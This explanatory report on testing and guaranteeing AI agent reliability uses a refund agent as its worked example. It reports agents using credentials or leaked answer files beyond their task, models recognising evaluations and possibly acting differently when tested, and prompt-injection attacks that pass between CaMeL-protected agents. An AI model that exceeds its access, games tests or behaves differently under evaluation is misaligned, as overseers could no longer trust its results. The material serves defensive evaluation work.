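Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but point out that current models are far from it on realistic tasks. Until models reach it, two that are equally accurate can fail in very different ways. They think the distinction would stop mattering in high-stakes work only at an accuracy of about 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They concede that agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

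The objection is partly right for the retailer's routine failures. An agent that gets 97% of real requests right has met the limit, whatever its scores on the other metrics. Those metrics are then mainly useful for explaining why it fails and checking whether one misreading could make a whole day's decisions wrong. The objection is much weaker for severe failures, because an agent's accuracy on refunds doesn't show how often it discloses payment data.

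### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at the same task. A stricter measure is pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts. According to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), pass^k was introduced with τ-bench. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt, its pass@8 is over 99.9999%, but its pass^8 is about 43% (0.9⁸).

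Pass@k makes sense when someone can check several attempts and keep the best one, as a programmer can with code that has good tests. It is a poor measure for the refund agent because every attempt may pay out money.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran models five times on each programming task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full credit all five times on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5.

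*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Each model attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6%.

If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every attempt, independent of the others, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of tasks. The real figure is far higher, so it must solve many tasks almost always and others rarely or never. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks but every time on only 10.9%, so its result on most tasks varied from one attempt to the next. A retailer could work around Opus 5's pattern by finding out which kinds of request fail and giving those to clerks,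 but it could do much less about the Qwen model's pattern.

Estimates of pass^k are imprecise when there are few runs. If an agent succeeds c times in n runs, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, but if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. The formula is right on average over many sets of ten runs, but a single set can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. A tester who wants to estimate pass^8 should therefore run each task far more than ten times.

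### Success at 50% and at 80%

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task an agent can complete, also depend heavily on the required success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and records how long the task takes a person. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

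In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and cautioned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The first estimates for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty.

Extending the same curve to the retailer's 97% would give a horizon of about 45 seconds. Like Ord's extrapolations to 99%, this estimate is not very reliable. Even so, a buyer who reads that an agent can do "five-hour tasks" should not assume that it can do five-minute tasks 97% of the time.

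### How much testing a 3% limit needs

Engineers usually express reliability as the probability that a system works without failure. Rabanser and colleagues don't think this approach transfers directly to agents in general, because nobody has defined what counts as a failure, which tasks the agent will face or what its operating conditions are. A retailer can define all three for a refund agent, using its written refund policy, its record of past requests and its description of the cases the agent may handle. Ordinary statistics then apply reasonably well.

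The simplest test allows no failures. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 3%, that chance falls below 5% at 99 trials. So if the agent gets 99 requests right in a row, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3%. A 1% limit, which the retailer might set for wrong refusals, requires 299 trials. Dividing 3 by the limit gives the approximate number of trials needed.

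Small benchmarks therefore can't show that an agent meets a strict limit. Passing all 26 τ-bench tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used would show only that an agent's failure rate is below about 11%.

The test with no failures is cheap but rejects most good agents. One with a true failure rate of 2%, comfortably within the limit, would pass only 13.5% of the time. With a larger sample, the retailer can allow some failures and still be strict about bad agents:

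| Requests tested | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 3% | At 2% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 5% | 13.5% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3% | 56% | Over 99% |
| 2,200 | 52 | 4% | 90% | Over 99% |

The retailer receives 2,200 requests in less than a week. If a clerk needs five minutes to judge each one, the test takes about 180 hours of work. The wages for that work are modest compared with the $34,000 a month the retailer expects to keep at the 3% limit. If the agent is much better than the limit requires, a smaller test is usually enough.

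The retailer should fix the sample size and the pass mark before the test starts, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also advises. If it instead repeats the 99-request test until the agent passes, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 3% has about a 40% chance of passing within ten tries.

The trials also have to be different requests, because an agent that fails a request once will probably fail it again. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured this by running agents repeatedly on the same tasks. For one agent, 78% of the variation in scores was between tasks and only 22% between runs of the same task. With that much similarity between runs, the retailer would learn about as much from 1,000 trials made up of 200 requests run five times each as from 240 different requests run once (1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.78)).

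Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether an agent handles the same task consistently. In the same study, an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time, which a single run of each task could not have revealed. The retailer can use many different requests to estimate the failure rate and repeat a small share of them to see how stable the agent's decisions are.

### Why testing cannot confirm the limit for disclosures

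By the same arithmetic, the retailer would need about 3.6 million requests without a disclosure to show with 95% confidence that the agent discloses payment data in less than one request in 1.2 million. At 10,000 requests a month, that would take thirty years. A test of 10,000 requests would be almost useless, because an agent exactly at the limit would have a 99.2% chance of passing it.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered programs that may fail at most about once in a billion hours. Testing one copy for that long would take roughly 114,000 years. They also argued that running several separately written programs side by side doesn't solve the problem. Their combined failure rate can be calculated from their individual rates only if the programs fail independently,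 and confirming this would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking how much confidence a clean record justifies. On their reasoning, if a system has run for a year without a failure and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another year without one, and about a 1 in 11 chance of running for ten more. An agent exactly at the retailer's limit would have a 37% chance of going ten years without a disclosure, so one clean year is weak evidence that an agent meets the limit.

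Other evidence can make up for some of the missing time. Suppose the harness lets the agent see card data in only one request out of 1,000. A disclosure could then happen only in those requests, so the limit for them would be one disclosure in 1,200. The retailer could check that with about 3,600 such requests, some of which it could write itself. But this works only if the harness keeps card data out of the other 999 requests, which the retailer has to establish by inspecting the system's design.

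### What can make a good result misleading

All of these calculations assume that the test requests resemble real ones. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. Raj and colleagues mention that leading models solved about 77% of tasks on the programming benchmark SWE-bench but scored only 36% on a variant that continuously adds new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, and the models may also have seen the older ones during training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists this kind of contamination, along with weak tests and leaked solutions, among the recurring problems in research on agents.

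The retailer can avoid most of this by drawing requests at random from its own recent traffic. But those customers were writing to clerks, and people may write differently to a machine. The simulated customers in the study by Li and colleagues always cooperated and never changed their minds, so even its low success rates may overstate how well the models would serve real customers.

Wrong answers in the test can make an agent look worse than it is. Researchers who checked τ-bench found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, and agents' measured accuracy rose noticeably when Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks. At a 3% limit, even a few such errors matter. The retailer's clerks get 2% of cases wrong, so if one clerk writes the answer key, a perfect agent will appear to fail about 2% of the time, and an agent whose true failure rate is 3% will appear to fail almost 5% of the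 time. The retailer could have two clerks judge each case separately and a supervisor settle any disagreement.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect. When the Princeton researchers audited their own software, they found that an agent could open a file containing the correct answers to GAIA's questions. In many cases the agent had also gone straight to a website that published them. The researchers blocked access to both. A retailer could make a similar mistake by testing its agent on old requests while the order database still shows which customers got refunds.

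Testers often have a language model grade the results because people are slow and expensive. This is risky when failures are subtle. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, had two experts review 100 randomly chosen agent runs. The experts judged 71.7% of them unsafe, while GPT-4.1 judged only 35.9% unsafe. GPT-4.1 often missed cases in which the agent carried out a harmful request without saying that it would. A newer model may grade better, since GPT-4.1 is old by now, but the retailer should check that before relying on one. If the grader misses half the wrong decisions, an agent that appears to fail 2% of the time really fails 4%.

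Where possible, a program should check what the agent changed. In the tests by Li and colleagues, many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the database, and only a check of the final records revealed the failure. For refunds, a program can compare the amount paid with the correct amount, and people can review a sample of the messages.

Attackers are a different problem because they don't choose requests at random. If one wording in 1,000 gets the agent to pay a refund the retailer doesn't owe, a random test of 99 requests will probably miss it. A dishonest customer who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every day or post it online. The retailer therefore can't use the failure rate on ordinary requests to estimate the most it could lose to fraud.

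Vijayvargiya and colleagues built tasks in which the user is honest but a third party, such as a customer or a colleague, tries to manipulate the agent. The seven models they tested behaved unsafely in 45% to 69% of the cases that reached a dangerous point. Those models date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers designed the tasks to provoke failures, so the figures don't predict how often a current refund agent would fail in ordinary use. They are still high enough that the retailer needs a separate test in which people deliberately try to cheat the agent, with the result reported apart from the 3%.

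Finally, an agent may behave differently when its input shows that it is being tested. The file paths in the Princeton software originally included the benchmark's name, which would have revealed the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This doesn't show that the models behaved better in tests, but if one did, running more trials of the same test wouldn't reveal it, because every trial would have the same bias.

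The retailer can remove most of the clues that the agent is being tested by running it on live requests for a week while only the clerks' decisions take effect. Nobody has published the answers to these requests, and little in the input distinguishes the trial from normal service. But this tests the agent's decisions better than its conversations, because the customers are replying to the clerks' questions, not the agent's. To test its conversations as well, the retailer would have to let the agent talk to some customers while a clerk approves each payment.

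## Choosing guarantees that testing cannot give

Trials can't confirm that the refund agent meets the retailer's limit of one disclosure in 1.2 million requests, so the retailer needs other grounds for relying on it. The retailer can let the agent act only on requests the agent will probably get right, limit what its actions can do, or control which text can influence those actions. Each method gives a guarantee that depends on certain assumptions, and each makes the agent less useful.

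### Acting only when the agent is probably right

In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases it will probably get right and declines the rest. For the refund agent, a program would give each proposed decision a risk score, carry out the decision if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise send the request to a clerk. The score could come from the model's stated confidence or from a second model that looks for mistakes.

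The harder task is choosing the threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for this with a proven bound. The retailer chooses a target α and collects n past requests for which it knows the right decision. It then picks the highest threshold at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of those requests that the agent would have acted on and got wrong. For the next request, this guarantees that

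P(the agent acts and is wrong) ≤ α

Suppose the retailer's limit is 3% and the agent gets 5% of requests wrong when it handles all of them. The retailer collects 999 past requests, and the agent gets 50 of them wrong. The retailer can raise the threshold until the agent would act on only 29 of those 50, because (29 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 3%. If the score is fairly good, the agent might then act on 900 of the 999 requests and hand 99 to clerks. At that rate, clerks would handle about 1,000 requests a month, costing the retailer about $4,000 of its $40,000 saving.

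The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the past requests and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The next request is therefore equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The extra 1 in the formula covers the possibility that the next request is a mistake, so at most 30 of the 1,000 are mistakes the agent would act on. The chance that the next request is one of them is then at most 3%. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how good the score is, which is an advantage when nobody can inspect the model.

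The bound limits the agent's mistakes as a share of all requests, not as a share of those it acts on. In the example, the agent acts on 900 requests and gets 29 wrong, or 3.2%. If the score were useless, the agent would have to hand over about 420 requests to stay within the bound, and it would still get 5% of the rest wrong. If the clerks get 2% of their 99 requests wrong, the agent and clerks together make about 31 mistakes, slightly over the limit, so the retailer should choose a target nearer 2.7%.

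Bounding the error rate among the decisions the agent acts on is harder, because a more cautious threshold can raise that rate by removing a larger share of the right decisions than of the wrong ones. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, adds a correction of 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1) to the target α, where n is the number of requests. K is the most places the threshold moves in the ranking of requests when the retailer leaves one request out. If K averages 5, the correction for 999 requests is about one percentage point, so the retailer would have to aim for about 2% to promise 3%.

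The agent also has to pass on a minimum number of requests. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a system's error rate is μ and the target for the cases it acts on is α, it must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases. For the refund agent, this is 2.1%, or about 206 requests a month. Reaching that minimum would take a score that separated every mistake from every right decision. Stated confidence fell far short of this in the Princeton tests, so the retailer would probably have to hand over many more requests.

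*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each tap or keystroke, and a second selects a response to the rejected ones, such as asking the user to confirm. The rate of unnecessary interventions was 19.2% on 150 harmful tasks and 0.4% on 150 harmless ones. On the harmful tasks, the system handled 80% correctly, compared with 44% for the phone agent AutoGLM alone, but its rate of harmful actions was slightly higher, at 4.4% compared with 3.6%. This is possible because the method keeps harm within a budget rather than minimizing it. *CORA* describes a 1% budget as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but its formula counts harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes.

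### When past cases are a poor guide

Exchangeability fails when requests change. In January, customers return gifts they didn't choose, and a new policy can make a previously right decision wrong. Fraudsters are a bigger problem because they can look for messages that get a low risk score. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate this assumption.

Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate exceeded the target. The system missed its target in 14 of 16 such cases. Continually adjusting the threshold didn't fix those cases, though it reduced violations from 60% to 4% in a test where conditions changed over time. A change of dataset is more abrupt than most changes a retailer will see, but the retailer should still reset the threshold whenever its policy, model or customers change noticeably.

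Even if nothing changes, the 3% is an average over both the next case and the cases used to set the threshold, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. One retailer's 999 requests might be unusually easy, which would make its threshold too lax until it collects new requests. Kotte uses a stricter version in which the threshold meets the target with a chosen confidence, such as 90%, but this requires more data or a more cautious threshold.

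Conformal risk control doesn't help with the limit for disclosures. Even if k is zero, the left side of the formula is 1/(n + 1). To meet a target of one in 1.2 million, the retailer would therefore need about 1.2 million past requests with known outcomes, which is ten years of traffic.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how one overall target can also hide dangerous errors. An agent paying an invoice may reasonably copy a description from an email, but it shouldn't let the email change the account that receives the money. In the paper's tests, fields that decide where an action goes, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of all fields. If attackers altered only those fields, a 1% error limit across all fields would permit errors in about 8% of the altered type (1%/0.12).

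Their solution is a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% target for recipients and accounts, errors stayed between 0% and 0.3% across six models, but the agents' usefulness on benign tasks was only 9.4% to 14.9%. These results also used a risk score that drew on the attacker's own text, which a real deployer wouldn't have. There may also be too little data on the most dangerous fields. Passwords and other credentials appeared so seldom that the lowest target the method could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

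*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) offers a guarantee that holds at any moment while the system runs, but the guarantee requires a verifier to check every answer, including those the system holds back. This is practical for tasks that a program can check easily, but the retailer would have no reason to use the agent if a clerk had to check every refund.

### Limits in ordinary software

For severe failures, the retailer can put limits in software that the model's output cannot change. Many developers already work this way. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents during 2025. Teams achieved reliability mainly through the design of the whole system and handled security by restricting what agents could do. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The study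 doesn't show how many failures these practices prevent.

The retailer could use four such limits:

| Limit | Guarantee for the refund agent | Main assumption | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the permissions the job needs) | It cannot read stored card numbers | It cannot reach another credential that permits this | Clerks answer some questions about payments | Card numbers reach it by another route |
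| Spending cap | It pays at most $500 per order and $20,000 a day | The payment service counts payments by every copy of the agent | Honest customers wait on very busy days | Wrong payments stay under the cap |
| Delayed payment | Staff can cancel a payment for 24 hours | Somebody notices the error in time | Customers wait an extra day | Nobody looks |
| Rule check before payment | It never refunds more than the order cost, or the same order twice | The order records are correct | Clerks handle valid exceptions | The rules omit something important |

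The $500 cap has to apply to the whole order, because with a cap on each payment the agent could still pay $2,000 in four parts. The daily cap limits the damage if the agent starts paying people at random, but it doesn't stop ordinary mistakes. If the average request is for $45, an agent that approved all 333 requests in a day would pay about $15,000 without reaching the cap. A cap on payments also doesn't protect customers whom the agent wrongly refuses.

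A delay makes a payment reversible, but it helps much less with messages. If the retailer holds each email for ten minutes, a person or a program still has to check it in that time, or the card number will be sent anyway.

Rule checks catch mistakes that a program can recognise from the records. For example, they can confirm before each payment that the order arrived within the return period and has not already been refunded. These checks will probably prevent many wrong payments, but the retailer still has to measure how often the agent is wrong about things the records don't show.

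### What remains when the agent cannot read card numbers

The retailer can pay refunds without showing the agent any card numbers. The agent sends an order number and an amount to the payment service, which returns the money to the card the customer used. Because the retailer keeps card numbers in the same table as delivery addresses, an engineer also has to move the card numbers to a separate table or give the agent a view that leaves them out.

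After that, the agent can't disclose a stored card number even if the model requests it, because the database refuses the query. The retailer doesn't need 3.6 million trials to confirm this. An engineer can inspect the permissions, log in with the agent's account and try to read the data. But the guarantee covers only that route, and several others may remain:

- Customers type card numbers into the chat or send photographs of receipts and bank statements.
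- Clerks have copied card numbers into the notes on old orders.
- The payment service returns a full payment record when something goes wrong.
- The agent finds a more powerful credential, as the coding agent at PocketOS did.

The first route is the hardest to close. The retailer can use a filter that masks anything resembling a card number before the text reaches the model, and can clear the agent's memory after every conversation. But the filter may miss a number that a customer spells out in words, and it can't read one in a photograph.

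Testing what gets through the filter is much easier than testing the original system. Suppose customers include a card number in one request out of 200, and the filter misses 1% of those numbers. Over ten years and 1.2 million requests, the model would see a card number about 60 times. If card numbers could leak no other way, the standard would allow the agent to disclose the number to somebody else in at most one of those 60 conversations. The retailer could check this with about 180 test conversations in which the model sees a card number, provided that none leads to a disclosure. It could check the filter with about 300 realistic messages, and run both tests within a working week.

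### Separating instructions from untrusted text

Permissions can't stop a dishonest customer from persuading the refund agent to pay, because the agent has to be able to pay. Developers can respond by designing the system so that outside text cannot change the agent's plan.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) does this with two language models. A privileged model reads the trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out, without directly reading any untrusted data (Garby, Gordon and Sands, *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but it cannot use tools and can only return values to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against security policies.

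CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but the refund agent's users are customers, and some of them are dishonest. The retailer would therefore have to supply the trusted instructions itself and treat every customer message as data. The program might look up the order, use the quarantined model to extract the customer's complaint about the item, apply the policy and then pay or refuse. A customer who writes "send $2,000 to this account" can't add a step to that program, but one who lies about the kettle can still get a refund because the program has to use the customer's description.

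Assessments differ on how much usefulness an agent loses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss as comparatively modest on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that switching on its policy checks halved task success. A retailer should therefore ask whether a reported success rate was measured with the checks on, because protection against data misuse depends on them.

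Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. If a secret determines whether the program skips a step, the tracking can miss that skipping the step reveals something about the secret. They built a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that every program in it has a security property. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The language also lets a developer make exceptions explicitly, so that an auditor can find them. The retailer would need such an exception, because a strict rule against letting a customer's message influence a payment would block every refund.

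Protecting each agent separately isn't always enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents that each used CaMeL and showed that an attack could still succeed when one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of its instructions. They then added a separate channel for untrusted data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new channel. The channel made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models. It may matter more than the drop from 0.2% to 0.0% suggests, because not all the attacks in the benchmark targeted the way agents pass text to each other, and an attacker who knew about this weakness could target it.

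### What a proof covers

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies while the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it uses any tool. The software turns the program into a diagram of every state it could reach, then searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it shows the model that path so that the model can write a better program. One rule is that the agent must never send money if untrusted text could have determined the recipient or the amount. The retailer could adopt this rule, since the recipient and the amount should both come from its own order records.

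Checking every path in the diagram gives a stronger guarantee than testing a sample of requests. The diagram includes some paths the real program would never take, especially through loops, so the check can reject a safe plan. The result also depends on the diagram representing the program correctly and the tools behaving as described.

A proof shows that a system follows a stated rule, which may not be the rule its author intended. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a policy for security staff that requires an incident ticket to be "resolved or escalated" before the agent finishes. The formula they use to illustrate it requires only that an open ticket is eventually closed. An agent that closed every ticket without reading it would satisfy the formula. Their system can use a language model to translate policies into formulas, but a person still has to check that each formula matches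 what the policy's author meant.

The same can happen with refunds. An engineer could prove that the agent never pays more than the price of the order, but the retailer wants the agent never to pay more than the retailer owes. If the customer broke the kettle, a $45 refund satisfies the first rule and violates the second. The engineer can't fix this by writing a better formula, because the order records don't show who broke the kettle.

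What developers intend a system to do can itself be harmful. Khlaaf distinguishes requirements, which describe what a system should do, from safety, which concerns the harm it may do even when it meets them. In her example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn, but a separate safety rule says it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other drivers to brake or swerve hard. A proof that the car always reaches the correct lane wouldn't show that it follows the safety rule. Similarly, an agent could follow a refund policy exactly and still harm customers if the policy is unfair.

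### Combining the evidence in a safety case

The retailer now has test results, database permissions, filters and perhaps a proof, but none of these alone shows that the agent is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Khlaaf considers safety cases, or similar methods, necessary because some dangers arise only from how the parts of a system interact.

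A safety case for payment data would start with the claim that the refund agent causes at most one disclosure in ten years on average, at 10,000 requests a month. The retailer would then divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot read stored card numbers | Inspection of its permissions and attempts to get around them | A forgotten copy of the data or a stronger credential |
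| The filter masks at least 99% of card numbers in messages | About 300 realistic messages with no misses | A format missing from the test, such as photographs |
| The agent rarely passes on a number that the filter misses | Test conversations with no disclosures | Memory carried over between customers |
| No other important route exists | The inventory, with a review by somebody outside the project | A route that nobody thought of |

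The last claim is the weakest, because no test can show that a list is complete. The retailer can allow for this by reserving part of its limit for unknown routes. If it reserves half, the agent may pass on a number in at most one in every 120 conversations where the filter misses it, and the test needs about 360 conversations instead of 180.

Two protections could also fail together. If the filter and a separate check on outgoing emails both look for 16 digits in a row, a card number with unusual spacing will get past both, so the retailer can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

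A safety case can make weak evidence look convincing, especially if its author needs approval to launch. The retailer should therefore have someone with no stake in the launch try to refute each claim.

### Matching the guarantee to the failure

The table gives the weakest guarantee an organisation should accept for each kind of failure. "Large" harm corresponds to a severe failure in the inventory.

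| Harm | Can staff undo it? | Weakest acceptable guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Yes | A measured failure rate within the limit |
| Modest | Partly or not at all | The same, plus a cap on the total loss |
| Large | Yes, before the harm becomes serious | A restore method that the agent cannot disable and that staff have tested, plus a limit on the size of each change |
| Large | No, or too late | Software outside the model that blocks the action, plus a safety case for the remaining routes |

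If software can't block a harmful action of the last kind without also stopping the agent from doing its job, the organisation shouldn't let the agent take that action on its own.

For the calendar assistant, a measured failure rate is enough for moving internal meetings. Inviting outsiders belongs in the last row, because the company cannot undo the leak if an outsider reads a meeting title that reveals planned layoffs. The company could remove the permission to invite outsiders, or have ordinary software replace the title of every external invitation with "Meeting". Replacing the title would make the assistant only slightly less useful, but the software would also have to remove the description and attachments.

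The refund agent's wrong refusals belong in the first row, as long as customers who complain can still get their money later. The retailer can measure these refusals against the separate 1% limit set for them and use conformal risk control to pass doubtful cases to clerks. Wrong payments belong in the second row, so they also need the caps. Disclosures of payment data belong in the last row, so the retailer removes the agent's access to card numbers and writes a safety case for what remains.

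The database agent needs the strongest guarantees. A slow query causes modest harm, so a measured failure rate and an automatic time limit are enough. For edits, the software should save the old values where the agent can't reach them and refuse any change that affects more than, say, 100 records. Most jobs don't involve deleting the production database, so the agent shouldn't have permission to do it. If a job requires deletions, the company can delay them and keep a separate backup, but it must also time a full restore. If the restore would come too late for customers, the deletion belongs in the last row.

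## When human approval can make up for an unreliable agent

An organisation whose agent isn't reliable enough can have a person approve its actions before they take effect. For the retailer, this would restore the check it removed when it let the agent pay refunds without a clerk. The benefit depends on how many of the agent's errors the reviewer catches, and recent experiments suggest that reviewers often miss most of them.

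### Why an unattended agent has to be more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, because a person who reviews an agent's suggestions can reject a bad one before it does harm. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

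If the refund agent got 10% of requests wrong and acted alone, it would make 800 more mistakes a month than the clerks. Those mistakes would cost $48,000, more than the $40,000 the agent saves. If it only proposed decisions and a clerk caught most of the bad ones, the retailer could still save money.

### What review catches and what it costs

If an agent gets a share p of its decisions wrong and reviewers catch a share c of those errors, the remaining error rate is

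p(1 − c)

An error rate of 10% falls to 2% if reviewers catch 80% of the errors, but only to 5% if they catch half. Reviewers would have to catch at least 70% to bring this agent within the retailer's 3% limit.

The formula holds only if reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they overturn a share f of the correct ones, the total error rate is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f. Clerks who catch 80% of the errors but overturn 2% of the correct decisions would leave a total error rate of 3.8%, which is over the limit.

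Reviewing all 10,000 requests at two minutes each takes 333 hours a month. At $30 an hour, that costs $10,000, or $1 of the $4 saved per request. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors and overturn nothing correct, the retailer keeps $30,000 a month and makes no more mistakes than before. If they catch half, it keeps $12,000 but exceeds its own limit. Reviewers may also need more than two minutes per request, and at five minutes the review would cost $2.50 of the $4.

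Reviewing everything is harder to justify when the agent makes fewer mistakes. With a 10% error rate, the agent's mistakes cost $60,000 a month, so a $10,000 review pays for itself if it catches 17% of them. With a 3% error rate, they cost $18,000, and the review has to catch 56%.

The retailer could instead review only the large refunds. Suppose 5% of requests are for more than $200, and a wrong decision on one of these costs $400 on average. Those 500 requests then account for a third of all losses. For an agent with a 3% error rate, and reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see, the monthly figures are:

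| What clerks review | Cost of review | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | $10,000 | $14,400 | $4,400 |
| Only requests over $200 | $500 | $4,800 | $4,300 |

The smaller review gains almost as much for a twentieth of the work, and a clerk with 17 requests a day can read each one properly. However, it would only lower a 10% error rate to 9.6%, so selective review can limit the worst losses but can't make a poor agent meet the 3% limit.

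Review is even less suited to enforcing the limit on disclosures of payment data. Suppose one outgoing email in 100,000 contains another customer's card number, and the agent sends one email per request. To meet the limit of one disclosure in 1.2 million requests, clerks would have to catch 92% of these emails. They would see one about every ten months, among roughly 100,000 harmless emails.

### How companies keep people involved

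Pan and colleagues' study of deployed agents also shows how companies rely on people. They interviewed 20 teams, of which 14 had agents in production and six were running pilots. Their survey had 47 optional questions and received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilots.

The finding that 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes is based on answers from only 60 of those 86 respondents. In the same answers, 47% of agents take fewer than five steps. These figures don't show how many agents need approval before they do something consequential. The kettle refund took only four steps, so an agent that stopped for a person after every ten steps could refund two customers before anyone checked.

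The builders most often named core technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority in development. Pan and colleagues therefore ask how unreliable agents reach production, and find that teams restrict what an agent can do and where. One team's agent investigates outages and writes bug reports, but engineers decide what to change. Others let agents write only inside a sandbox and check the results before using them. About half of the agents in the survey serve the company's own employees, who can spot errors before they reach a customer. Even agents that serve outsiders usually assist an expert who checks their output. Some teams have a second model score the agent's answers, and experts review the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest.

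The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from companies willing to talk, and the study left out agents that never reached a pilot. It shows where successful teams put people in the workflow, but it doesn't measure how many errors those people catch.

### How often people approve without reading

Approval fatigue and automation bias can make human review weaker than it looks. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less and less scrutiny after seeing many of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it.

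Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. If the retailer's clerks caught errors at those rates, an agent with a 10% error rate would still get 8.3% to 9.5% of requests wrong after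 review.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and a clerk who has to answer for the refunds might be more careful. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

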